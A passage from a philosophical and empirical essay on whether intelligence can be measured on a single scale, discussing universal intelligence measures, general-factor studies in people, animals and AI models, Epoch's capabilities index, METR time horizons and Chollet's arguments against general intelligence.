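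People also say "smarter" when one mind falls slightly short of dominating another. Suppose a squirrel scores 10 at remembering acorns and a person scores 2, but the person scores 10 and the squirrel 2 on each of 99 other tasks. The person doesn't dominate the squirrel, but the squirrel comes out ahead only if remembering acorns counts for more than the other 99 tasks combined. Few people would accept those weights. A system that comes close to dominance is ahead on nearly every weighting that anyone would defend, and this is enough for Bostrom's definition, which refers to "virtually all domains".

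### Too many possible scores

Chilson and Schwitzgebel have a stronger argument against a single scale. They argue against the familiar ordering of intelligence that runs from nematodes up through frogs and cats to apes. They imagine someone carefully building an overall score by sorting all cognitive tasks into types, giving each type a weight, testing a system on all of them and combining the results, perhaps with a rule that severe incompetence at something important lowers the total. They argue that another, about equally plausible score would still give a very different result.

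Progress in measurement could undermine Kelly's argument, because he relies on the lack of a metric and admits that someone might find one. The problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise is that there are too many possible metrics. Testing each ability more precisely would not reduce the number of metrics, since test results cannot determine how much each ability ought to count.

They also doubt that anyone can draw up a neutral list of tasks. Humans tend to choose tasks that humans are good at, in places where humans can live. We would achieve almost none of our goals in the deep sea or at the centre of a star, and we can't detect electrical fields in water. It would be unfair for a dolphin to think us stupid for this, just as it would be unfair to blame a computer for doing nothing after leaving it in the desert without power. Even among human abilities, someone has to decide what belongs on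 the list. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it is unclear why it should be grouped with solving verbal puzzles.

The argument works against any claim to have found the one correct score. It is weaker against comparisons that come out the same way on every plausible score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make one of these comparisons themselves when they write that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people by "almost any plausible metric of narrowness". If nearly all plausible metrics can give the same result for narrowness, nearly all plausible metrics of capability could also rank some future machine above people.

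Whether such lists are unfairly biased towards humans also depends on what they are for. A fair comparison of dolphins with people should include tasks that matter to dolphins. But if we want to know whether machines could outperform people at the work people do, a list of human work is the right one.

### What one strange mistake proves

Chilson and Schwitzgebel apply the same reasoning to people who think little of AI. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that no person notices, but an image-recognition program will then misidentify what it shows. Some critics treat these errors as proof that the program never understood the pictures. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues studied such images in 2015 and compared the programs to a Potemkin village, an impressive front with nothing behind it.

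A 2019 experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues supports another explanation. They found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. On Chilson and Schwitzgebel's reading, the programs reason in an alien way and have blind spots in unfamiliar places. People have blind spots too, and we don't conclude that we lack general intelligence because optical illusions fool us.

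They call a mind "strange" when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from ours, and they expect even the most capable AI systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look easy. A few bizarre failures therefore don't prove that a system lacks general intelligence. By the same rule, enthusiasts can't infer broad ability from a high score on an IQ test.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel suspect that critics who dismiss a system over one blunder are assuming a linear scale, but people can believe in a single scale without dismissing a system for one blunder. One blunder would settle a system's rank only if every system that passed a hard test also passed all the easier ones. If the overall score is an average, high scores on some tests can make up for a low score on another. System A gets 2 out of 10 for negotiating and still comes first when programming counts for most.

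A system that reliably fails at a task people reliably perform doesn't dominate people on any list of tasks that includes that one. How far it falls short depends on how many such tasks there are and how important they are, which nobody can learn from one example.

### A universal measure of intelligence

The most ambitious way to avoid choosing a list of tasks is to include every task. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then expresses that definition mathematically.

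An agent here is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with new observations and with rewards, which are numbers showing how well the agent is doing. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses "up" or "down" on each turn and earns a reward whenever its choice differs from its previous one. The rewards halve each turn, so the total can't exceed 1. An agent that always alternates earns every reward, one that always chooses "up" earns nothing, and one that chooses at random earns about half the total. Chess, an exam or a business could also be an environment, with its own rules for rewards.

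Legg and Hutter then add up the agent's expected reward in every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all have the same weight. Simpler environments count for more, and the simplicity of an environment depends on the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Each extra bit of program halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. In symbols:

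Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ an environment, K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment, and V(π, μ) the total reward the agent can expect there. The sum over all the environments is one number, Υ, the agent's universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also produces those four numbers but continues with 58. Both answers fit the series, but we would think it odd to choose 58. Because simple environments have more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do better on the measure.

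No agent can score above 1 on the scale, because no environment gives a total reward of more than 1 and the environments' weights add up to no more than 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment it might be in, gives simpler ones a higher starting probability, and always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. No computer could run AIXI exactly, although Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that ordinary programs can get as close to its score as we like. The best-known mathematical version of a single scale of intelligence therefore contradicts the claim that the scale is unlimited.

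Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on estimating the score in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, and they say that turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

A high score on this scale may not indicate the kind of intelligence people worry about in machines smarter than humans. A program could in principle outscore us by doing well in a huge number of tiny artificial worlds and still be unable to run a shop. Legg and Hutter reason that Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion, would score lower than a very simple learner that keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it counts for little in the score, and Deep Blue is useless at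 everything else. Legg and Hutter don't know how humans would score. Much of the human brain specialises in handling information from human senses, so they wonder whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as we do.

Even AIXI, the agent with the highest score, is not the best at every task. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of self-driving cars. Google's driving system is a better choice than AIXI for driving a car, because it has plenty of knowledge about roads and AIXI begins with none. The driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

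*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for defining the measure this way. An agent that knows nothing about its surroundings may be wise to try simple explanations first, but we know a good deal about the world in which we want to compare machines with people. We can also learn little about how much a problem matters from the length of the program that describes it.

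### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A language designed for chess might describe the game in one short command, while another would need pages of rules. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the language is determined by a reference machine, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching reference machines changes the length of any program by at most a fixed number of bits, because one machine can always imitate the other using a translation program. But each bit doubles or halves a weight in the formula, so even this limited change in length can have a large effect on the weights.

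Suppose two agents, P and Q, each act in two environments. P earns 0.8 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and Q earns the reverse. If one reference machine needs 3 bits to describe the first environment and 5 bits to describe the second, the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, and P wins by about 0.103 to 0.038. If another machine needs two bits more for the first environment and two fewer for the second, Q wins by the same margin.

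Legg and Hutter knew that the ranking of agents could depend on the choice of reference machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter showed that for any program that could act as an agent, including one that does nothing, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as we like. Even AIXI can score close to the minimum if we build it with one reference machine and grade it with another. They concluded that intelligence on this measure is "entirely subjective".

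Their proofs rely on rigged environments. In one, a single first action brings the agent the full reward for ever, and any other first action brings nothing for ever. In their illustration, this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, so an agent that happens to choose the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and an agent that doesn't scores below 0.001, however well either would do elsewhere.

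No sensible person would grade agents this way, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the reference machines behind two of their main proofs unnatural. But it is hard to say what would make a reference machine natural, and they report that an earlier attempt to derive an answer mathematically failed. Even if we required any new machine to be easy to translate into one we already trust, someone would still have to choose the trusted one.

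Leike and Hutter's result partly supports Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who claim that any score will always have a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different answer. Leike and Hutter prove that rival scores with very different answers exist, but they leave open how many of them a reasonable person would accept.

Leike and Hutter also prove that no agent dominates another across all computable environments, where dominating means doing at least as well in every environment and better in some. If one agent did dominate another, the two would have to behave differently in some situation. We could then construct an environment that leads both agents into that situation, rewards the supposedly inferior agent's choice for ever and gives nothing for the other choice. The supposedly inferior agent would do better in that environment, so the other agent could not dominate it.

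Dominance therefore has to be defined over a limited list of tasks, and so does any useful sense of "smarter". If being smarter meant doing at least as well in every conceivable environment, a person would not be smarter than a program that does nothing. Kelly would then be right that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but "smarter than a squirrel" and "smarter than a stone" would be meaningless too.

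### Abilities that come from limits

In a 2016 review of Bostrom's book, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence took a superintelligence to be a machine that outperforms humans in every facet of intelligence. He argued that such a machine might be impossible because some human abilities arise from human limits.

Lawrence's main example is how slowly people communicate. He divides the speed at which a system computes by the speed at which it can share information. A computer that does ten billion calculations a second and has a one-gigabit connection has a ratio of about 10. For a person, using rough guesses of a thousand trillion calculations and 100 bits of communication a second, the ratio is about ten trillion. We can share only a small part of what we think, so we have to work out what other people know, want and expect us to say. Computers can send each other what they have computed.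 If our emotional intelligence developed because of this limit on communication, a machine might need the same limit to match it, and would then lose the advantage of fast communication.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has made a related point about human intelligence. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she called it a fallacy to think we can describe intelligence "purely", apart from the limitations, biases and goals of the creature that has it. Human learning depends on motives such as curiosity and habits such as watching where other people look.

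Lawrence's explanation of how people acquired an ability doesn't settle whether a machine could match it by another route. People judge chess positions partly by intuition because they can't calculate very many moves ahead. Computers can, and they beat us at chess. Lawrence himself writes that machines might already be able to predict our behaviour better than we can, because they process so much data about us. A fast machine could also run a slow process as one of its parts, so it could have the bottleneck there without having it everywhere.

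His objection is strongest where the limit is part of the task. Nobody can comfort a widow as a fellow widow without having lost a husband, and a machine that could share its thoughts instantly could not show the patience of someone who has to listen. A few such tasks would prevent a machine from dominating us in every facet. It could still meet Bostrom's definition, which allows exceptions, unless these tasks made up a large share of what people do.

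### One system or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any system will outperform people at virtually all intellectual tasks, and expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from brains. That difference is a good reason to expect machines to make different mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect them to keep making more mistakes than people at any particular task, since a system can work in an alien way and still become more reliable than a person.

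Kelly makes a similar forecast about single machines and supports it with an analogy to physical strength. Two hundred years after the industrial revolution, machines as a class can outdo any person at running, lifting and precise cutting, but no single machine can beat an average person at everything that person does. The analogy is sound within limits, but it also shows that the lack of a single all-round machine may matter little. Cranes and lorries took over most heavy lifting and carrying, although each does only part of that work.

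The test scores can show how a group dominates a system that none of its members dominates alone. Another system, D, might score 3 for programming, 8 for negotiating and 7 for planning. Neither A nor D dominates C. But if A does all the programming and D does everything else, the pair scores 9, 8 and 7, and dominates C on all three tests.

Real work is harder to divide. A person or program has to know which system to give each task to, and some tasks need several abilities at once. Negotiating a contract for new software, for example, requires judging what the other side will accept and what the programmers can build, often in the same conversation. Two specialists that communicated badly might do worse at this than C, which is mediocre at both.

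The lack of a single scale leaves all these possibilities open. Kelly and his opponents still have to settle whether one system, or a group of systems working together, will come close to dominance over people in the tasks people care about.

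## How much one number captures in people, animals and AI models

Anyone can give a mind a single score by choosing some tests, weighting them and adding up the results. The score's usefulness depends on how much it predicts. We learn almost nothing from the total if people who excel at one test do no better than average at the rest. But if the best person at one test is also the best at all the others, the total captures nearly everything and the choice of weights hardly matters. Evidence can therefore partly test Kelly's (2017) claim that intelligence is not a single dimension, and that evidence differs for people, animals and AI models.

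### Finding a common factor

Psychologists begin with a table with a row for each person and a column for each test. They rescale every column to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a test marked out of 200 doesn't outweigh a test marked out of 10. They then calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means scores on the two tests rise and fall exactly together, and a correlation of 0 means neither score helps predict the other.

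The next step is to find the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component. Its share of the total variance (variance measures how much scores differ) shows how well one number per person can stand in for the whole table. If every pair among k tests has the same correlation r, the share is:

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

The first principal component of five standardised tests captures 20 per cent of the variance in scores if the tests are unrelated, 60 per cent if they all correlate at 0.5, and 100 per cent if they correlate perfectly. The percentage also depends on the number of tests. At a correlation of 0.5, it is 75 per cent for two tests and about 53 per cent for twenty, so comparing percentages from studies with different numbers of tests is risky. Factor analysis, a related method, first sets aside the part of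 each test's variance that it shares with no other test.

A strong common factor shows that scores move together, but not why. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this point against the idea of general intelligence in 1916. Suppose each mind contains 100 small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws on a random 60 of them. Any two tests will then share about 36 abilities, and their scores will correlate at about 36 ÷ 60, or 0.6. The first component of five such tests will account for 68 per cent of the variance, even though these minds have no general ability.

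Thomson's explanation is one of several that don't require a single cause. Another is that abilities may help one another grow, as when a child who reads well picks up more knowledge, which makes further reading easier. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore separates the statistical regularity from the theory that one mental capacity produces it, which could be wrong even if the regularity is beyond dispute.

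### People

In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain this. Krakauer reports that the first component of a set of human mental tests typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance. *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024) quotes an interview in which Richard Haier, then editor of the journal *Intelligence*, called g "the most replicated finding in all of psychology".

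The factor also depends little on which tests are used. In 2004, Wendy Johnson and colleagues gave 436 adults three sets of tests, and the general factors correlated at more than 0.95. This limits the objection that any way of weighting tasks has an equally plausible rival, because rival weightings rank people in nearly the same order as long as the tests resemble those psychologists normally use.

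The psychologist Howard Gardner objects to that last condition. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain, he argued in 1983 that people have a readiness for various specific operations rather than an all-purpose mechanism for handling information. His list of intelligences includes music, bodily movement and dealing with other people, which standard tests barely cover. A strong g on those tests therefore doesn't show that the same number would capture these other abilities.

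In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the biologist Stephen Jay Gould objected to treating the statistic as a thing in the head. He also pointed out that a statistician can replace the single general factor with several factors for clusters of tests, such as verbal and spatial ones, and fit the same correlations equally well. Defenders of g reply that the clusters usually correlate with one another, so a general factor reappears one level up. John Carroll found this hierarchy when he reanalysed more than 460 sets of data for a book published in 1993. His result supports g as a summary but doesn't answer Gould's objection about causes, because Thomson's random samples of abilities would also produce correlated clusters.

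g describes how people differ from one another. Nearly every adult can recognise a face and follow a conversation, so these abilities contribute little to the differences, however much cognition they require. A person's g ranks them only against other people, and we can't extend the scale to an octopus or a language model by assuming that they differ from us in the way we differ from each other.

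### Animals

Kelly listed eight animals, including a horse and a blue whale, and said nobody can rank them by intelligence. He found "no single metric" for their intelligence, only separate metrics for many types of cognition.

Researchers had already looked for a common factor in animals. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the studies and judged that the results for rodents and primates were consistent with a common factor. They warned that researchers still had to check, particularly in primates, whether this factor reflected general intelligence. An animal can also do well on many tests because it is bold, hungry or calm around people.

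Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests. The average correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), which they regarded as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. If five tests all correlate with each other at 0.185, their first principal component accounts for about 35 per cent of the variance in scores, compared with 20 per cent if the tests are unrelated.

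Most of this research compares individuals of one species, such as one mouse with another, so a factor that ranks mice doesn't rank them against parrots. To rank Kelly's eight animals, researchers would have to give them all comparable tests, although the animals have different senses, limbs and appetites, and a blue whale is too large to test in a laboratory. Kelly is too sweeping if he means that animals have no measurable common factor at all, but he is right about the eight he lists.

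### Factor studies of AI models

The same method works on AI models if each model is treated as a test-taker and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, as a test. Ilić and Gignac did this in 2024 with 591 language models and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer reports that a general factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variance. Ilić and Gignac preferred to say that the factor measured achievement, because it resembled stored knowledge and they saw little sign that the models could reason about unfamiliar problems. In the same year, Ruan and colleagues reduced benchmark scores to a few principal components and used these to predict how models would do on new tasks.

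Krakauer's own data cover 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had scores on all five benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variance, far more than g does in people.

Strong correlations between AI models' test scores don't by themselves show that machines have more general intelligence than people. The scores may correlate partly because each generation of models has improved on the last in nearly every respect. Similarly, if children aged from 5 to 15 were tested in spelling, running and lifting weights, their scores would correlate strongly because older children are better at all three. This would not show that spelling and lifting draw on one ability. Krakauer therefore subtracted from each score the part predicted by the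 model's release date. The first component's share fell to 77 per cent, so a large common factor remains among models of the same age.

Release date is only one thing that could push all the scores up together. Developers train most language models in similar ways, on overlapping collections of internet text, and they all try to do well on the same benchmarks. Some spend far more on computing than others. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis by Kearns (2026), examined model size, usually measured by the number of adjustable parameters. In data from a public leaderboard of language models, the dominant factor appeared to be largely a stand-in for size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size affects several separate abilities, which in turn affect scores. In that statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared, and predictions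 of scores on new benchmarks were more accurate than those from the scaling-law method of Ruan and colleagues.

This undermines the idea of a single mental capacity inside the models. But if enlarging a model improves most of its abilities, developers can still raise many capabilities together by building larger models. Size could become a weaker common cause of these abilities, however, because developers can train a small model intensively in one subject.

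Krakauer thinks the common factor is already weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 per cent among seven models from the next six months, and 64 per cent among four later ones. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a trend. When he added the models one by one in order of release, the component still accounted for 93 per cent of the variance after the last was added. Newer models also tend to score near the top of older benchmarks, which leaves only small differences to correlate.

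Krakauer's evidence for specialisation is better in one respect. After he removed the first component, scores in competition mathematics and graduate science still rose and fell together (a correlation of 0.59), as did scores in school mathematics and programming (0.53). School mathematics and graduate science were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80). These clusters may reflect real differences between models. He also reports that the ten leftover correlations average −0.24, but that average follows almost entirely from the arithmetic and isn't evidence of such differences. The first component weights the five benchmarks nearly equally, so after its removal each model's leftovers must add up to about zero, and the five sets of leftovers must then correlate at about −0.25 on average.

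### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, uses the common factor to measure the capabilities of AI models. Models soon score near 100 per cent on any given benchmark, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have few useful tests in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to compare them through other models and benchmarks that overlap with both. Epoch AI uses this method to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 41 benchmarks, according to its *Overview*.

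Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. The formula is:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50 per cent. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08 respectively. At a capability of 140, the formula predicts 25 per cent on ARC-AGI and 39 per cent on WeirdML. At 150, it predicts 72 and 59 per cent. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from benchmark scores alone, without data on dates or computing power.

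Because every slope is positive, the formula assumes that a model with a higher capability will score higher on every benchmark, apart from noise. Suppose a person solves nearly all of a set of visual puzzles but guesses at graduate-level chemistry, while a model does the reverse. No pair of capability scores on the index can reproduce both results. The index works as well as it does because the same tasks tend to be hard for different AI models. Epoch AI cautions that it reflects how difficult tasks are for AI models, not for people.

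Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The index has no maximum because its formula leaves room for a higher capability even at a score of 99.9 per cent. This is not evidence about whether intelligence has a limit. The equal spacing of the index's points is also a modelling choice. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of extra intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

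On this scale, o1-mini, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 137 in September 2024. OpenAI's o3 scored 147 in April 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 that November, with a 90 per cent interval from about 152 to 158. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen almost linearly since o1-mini, by about 14 points a year.

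Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks on different subjects correlated almost as strongly as benchmarks on the same subject. Epoch AI warned that benchmarks will agree more when they cover many years of models, since a 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the index's underlying data. One component accounted for about half of the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks. This is lower than Krakauer's 90 per cent, but Epoch AI used many more benchmarks, which usually lowers the share. Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more orderly than they are.

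The next largest component was only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on programming and computer tasks, and this did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

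Epoch AI uses Claudiness to compare two explanations of the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance at unlike tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance at all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, and Epoch AI suggests a better test, which is to see whether models with high general scores do well at an unusual task that no developer has trained for.

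The answer matters for the argument about self-improving machines, because Chalmers's version depends on improvements in one ability, such as skill at AI research, also improving others. In the deep world, progress in research ability would probably come with progress in planning and persuasion. In the contingent world, people or machines would have to work on each ability separately.

### Uneven profiles

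Even when models' test scores share a strong common factor, a model can be much better at some things than others. Suppose every model's score in a new kind of game is exactly one hundredth of its score in science. The two tests then correlate perfectly, and one number predicts both, yet every model is far better at science. Factor analysis first rescales each test to the same average and spread, which removes this kind of difference.

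Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* recalculates a model's score from the benchmarks in one field, which shows some of the variation that an overall score leaves out. A model might get 160 for mathematics and 155 overall. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model can get a low general score despite being very capable in its own field.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models out of 100, with 10 points for each of ten broad abilities taken from the research on people that Carroll summarised. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57. Someone planning to use GPT-5 would learn little from that total, because the model got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 4 out of 10 for visual processing, and zero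 for storing new long-term memories.

That profile dates from 2025, and weaknesses can shrink quickly. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, puts the test-taker in small, unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve every game. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent when the benchmark came out in March 2026. By then, models were already scoring around 90 per cent on graduate-level science questions. That September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent using the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

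OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a much higher figure, 99.9 per cent. As noze's *GPT-6 Astra* explains, that result came from a different harness, with an adapter for OpenAI's own system. The adapter includes features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view. The lower figure allows a fairer comparison with other models, while the higher one shows what the same model can do with support designed for it. The 37-point gap between the two harnesses is a reason not to treat either figure as a fixed amount of ability inside the model.

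Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a benchmark, based on a complex board game, that tests whether AI systems improve at a task with repeated attempts. Early results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience, which fits GPT-5's score of zero for storing new memories.

### Has anything grown exponentially?

Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence, "no matter how you measure it". He added that AI was not getting twice as smart every three years, or even every ten. Princeton CITP's plot of computer chess ratings, which formed a straight line, supported his claim at the time.

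METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has since produced a measure that does double. It times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. METR fits a curve to the results to find the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

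| Model | Date | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. The time horizon grew about 61-fold in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5, doubling about every five months. The correction barely changes that rate. METR estimated a doubling time of roughly 196 days for all models since 2019 and 89 days for those since 2024. Later estimates by others are closer to four months.

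METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the last row of the table is a lower bound. We can't tell from it whether growth has sped up or slowed since.

Kelly's claim no longer holds for every measure of performance. By his test of regular doubling, task horizons have grown exponentially for several years, although the doubling time has varied. He did say that things might change, and he could not have known about this series, which starts with models from 2019.

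Over the same period, Epoch's index has risen in a straight line. The two results are compatible. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double 2.8 times a year, or about every 130 days, which is close to the recent estimates. Steady growth in points also means exponential growth in the ratio of marks won to marks lost on a benchmark. A gain of 14 points multiplies that ratio by about 19 on ARC-AGI and by about 3 on WeirdML.

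Both series also sped up in 2024, but the size of the change depends on which one we use. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found an acceleration of 90 per cent in the index from April and 40 per cent in METR's horizons from October.

METR's measure has an advantage over the index because it is in hours, and two hours is twice as long as one. But a model with twice the horizon isn't necessarily twice as smart. Suppose that for each minute a task would take a person, a model has a 1 per cent chance of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. It will complete half of all tasks that take a person 69 minutes, so its horizon is 69 minutes. If its chance of a mistake falls to 0.5 per cent, its horizon doubles to 138 minutes, although its reliability per minute has risen only from 99 to 99.5 per cent. If the chance of a mistake kept halving at regular intervals, the horizon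 would grow exponentially even if knowledge and insight did not.

The horizon also depends on the success rate required. The model with a 1 per cent chance of a mistake per minute has a 50 per cent horizon of 69 minutes, but its 80 per cent horizon is only about 22 minutes. The series covers only tasks that METR can set and score, so a long horizon in software is weak evidence that a model could handle a long negotiation or a week of nursing. The horizon that has doubled is the length, in hours of skilled human work, of the tasks of this kind that a machine can finish about half the time.

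## Whether general intelligence exists

Whether a machine's skill in software carries over to other kinds of work depends on how general its abilities are. Bostrom thought this generality mattered a great deal. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote a passage in which he lists specialists that already outperform humans, such as bats at interpreting sonar and calculators at arithmetic, and adds that "additional profound issues" arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence. Kelly, Chollet and LeCun have each denied that general intelligence exists.

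They and their opponents use "general" for at least three different abilities:

- Universal intelligence: performing as well as possible on every possible problem.
- Broad learning: being able to learn a very wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones.
- The human range: being able to do the things that people can do.

No finite system can have universal intelligence. The ability to learn many kinds of tasks comes in degrees, and a mind can have a lot of it and still find some tasks impossible. Matching the range of things people can do is a narrower goal. A machine could reach it without being able to learn anything new, if its makers had already trained it to do everything people do.

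The risk argument depends on machines outperforming people at most intellectual work. A machine could do that through broad learning, or by covering the human range at a high enough standard, without universal intelligence. A proof that universal intelligence is impossible therefore does not undermine the risk argument unless it also rules out broad learning or such coverage of the human range.

### Kelly's trade-off

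Kelly's second heresy is that humans do not have general-purpose minds, and neither will AIs. In The Technium, he imagines a space of all possible intelligences, with the human kind in a corner. Our minds evolved over millions of years to keep our species alive on this planet, and he sees no reason to treat them as the central type from which specialised ones branch.

Kelly supports this with the engineering rule that nobody can optimise every feature of a design at once. A Swiss Army knife does many jobs acceptably but none very well. He argues that a "do everything" mind likewise can't match specialised agents at everything they do.

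The trade-off is real when skills compete for the same resources. Suppose a machine has 100 units of computing power, and its score at each task equals the number of units it devotes to that task. A specialist scores 100 at its only task. A generalist that divides its units equally among ten tasks scores 10 at each, so it loses to a specialist at every task. But if people score 5 at each task, the generalist beats them at all ten. Kelly compares the all-round machine with specialised machines, but the risk argument depends on how it compares with people.

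His rule also assumes a fixed budget. With 1,000 units, the generalist in this example would equal every specialist. Evolution had much less freedom to enlarge the budget than engineers do, because a human brain has to run on about 20 watts and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post written against Kelly and Hoel, argues that the trade-offs in human cognition do not limit artificial superintelligence. Machines also face trade-offs, since computing power costs money, but their budgets can grow far beyond a brain's.

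Skills also don't always compete. Learning to read makes someone better at law, medicine and history together. Whether a general machine does worse than the specialists depends on how much its tasks have in common, and we can't learn that from Kelly's rule.

### Chollet's essay of 2017

Chollet, who created Keras, a programming library for building neural networks, made a more detailed case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. Yudkowsky replied that December in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, quoting the essay at length and responding passage by passage.

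Chollet argues that intelligence is situational. A brain is one part of a larger system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He gives several reasons for thinking that no mind is general:

- A mathematical result, the no-free-lunch theorem, shows that "no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems".
- Every intelligent system we know is specialised. The AI programs of 2017 played Go or sorted images into 10,000 categories. An octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human at being human.
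- A human brain depends on a human body. Chollet doubts that a newborn's brain, placed in an octopus, would learn to use eight limbs or survive for more than a few days.
- A human mind also depends on human culture. He writes that children who grow up in the wild can no longer acquire language when they return to civilisation.

Chollet concludes that improving a system's brain alone cannot make it arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output. The mind, its body and its surroundings would have to develop together.

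He thinks that civilisation as a whole may eventually produce artificial brains more intelligent than any one person's, but he denies that such a brain could then build a better one by itself. That claim is about self-improvement, and his 2026 post on an upper bound is about limits. Either could be right even if some minds are general.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

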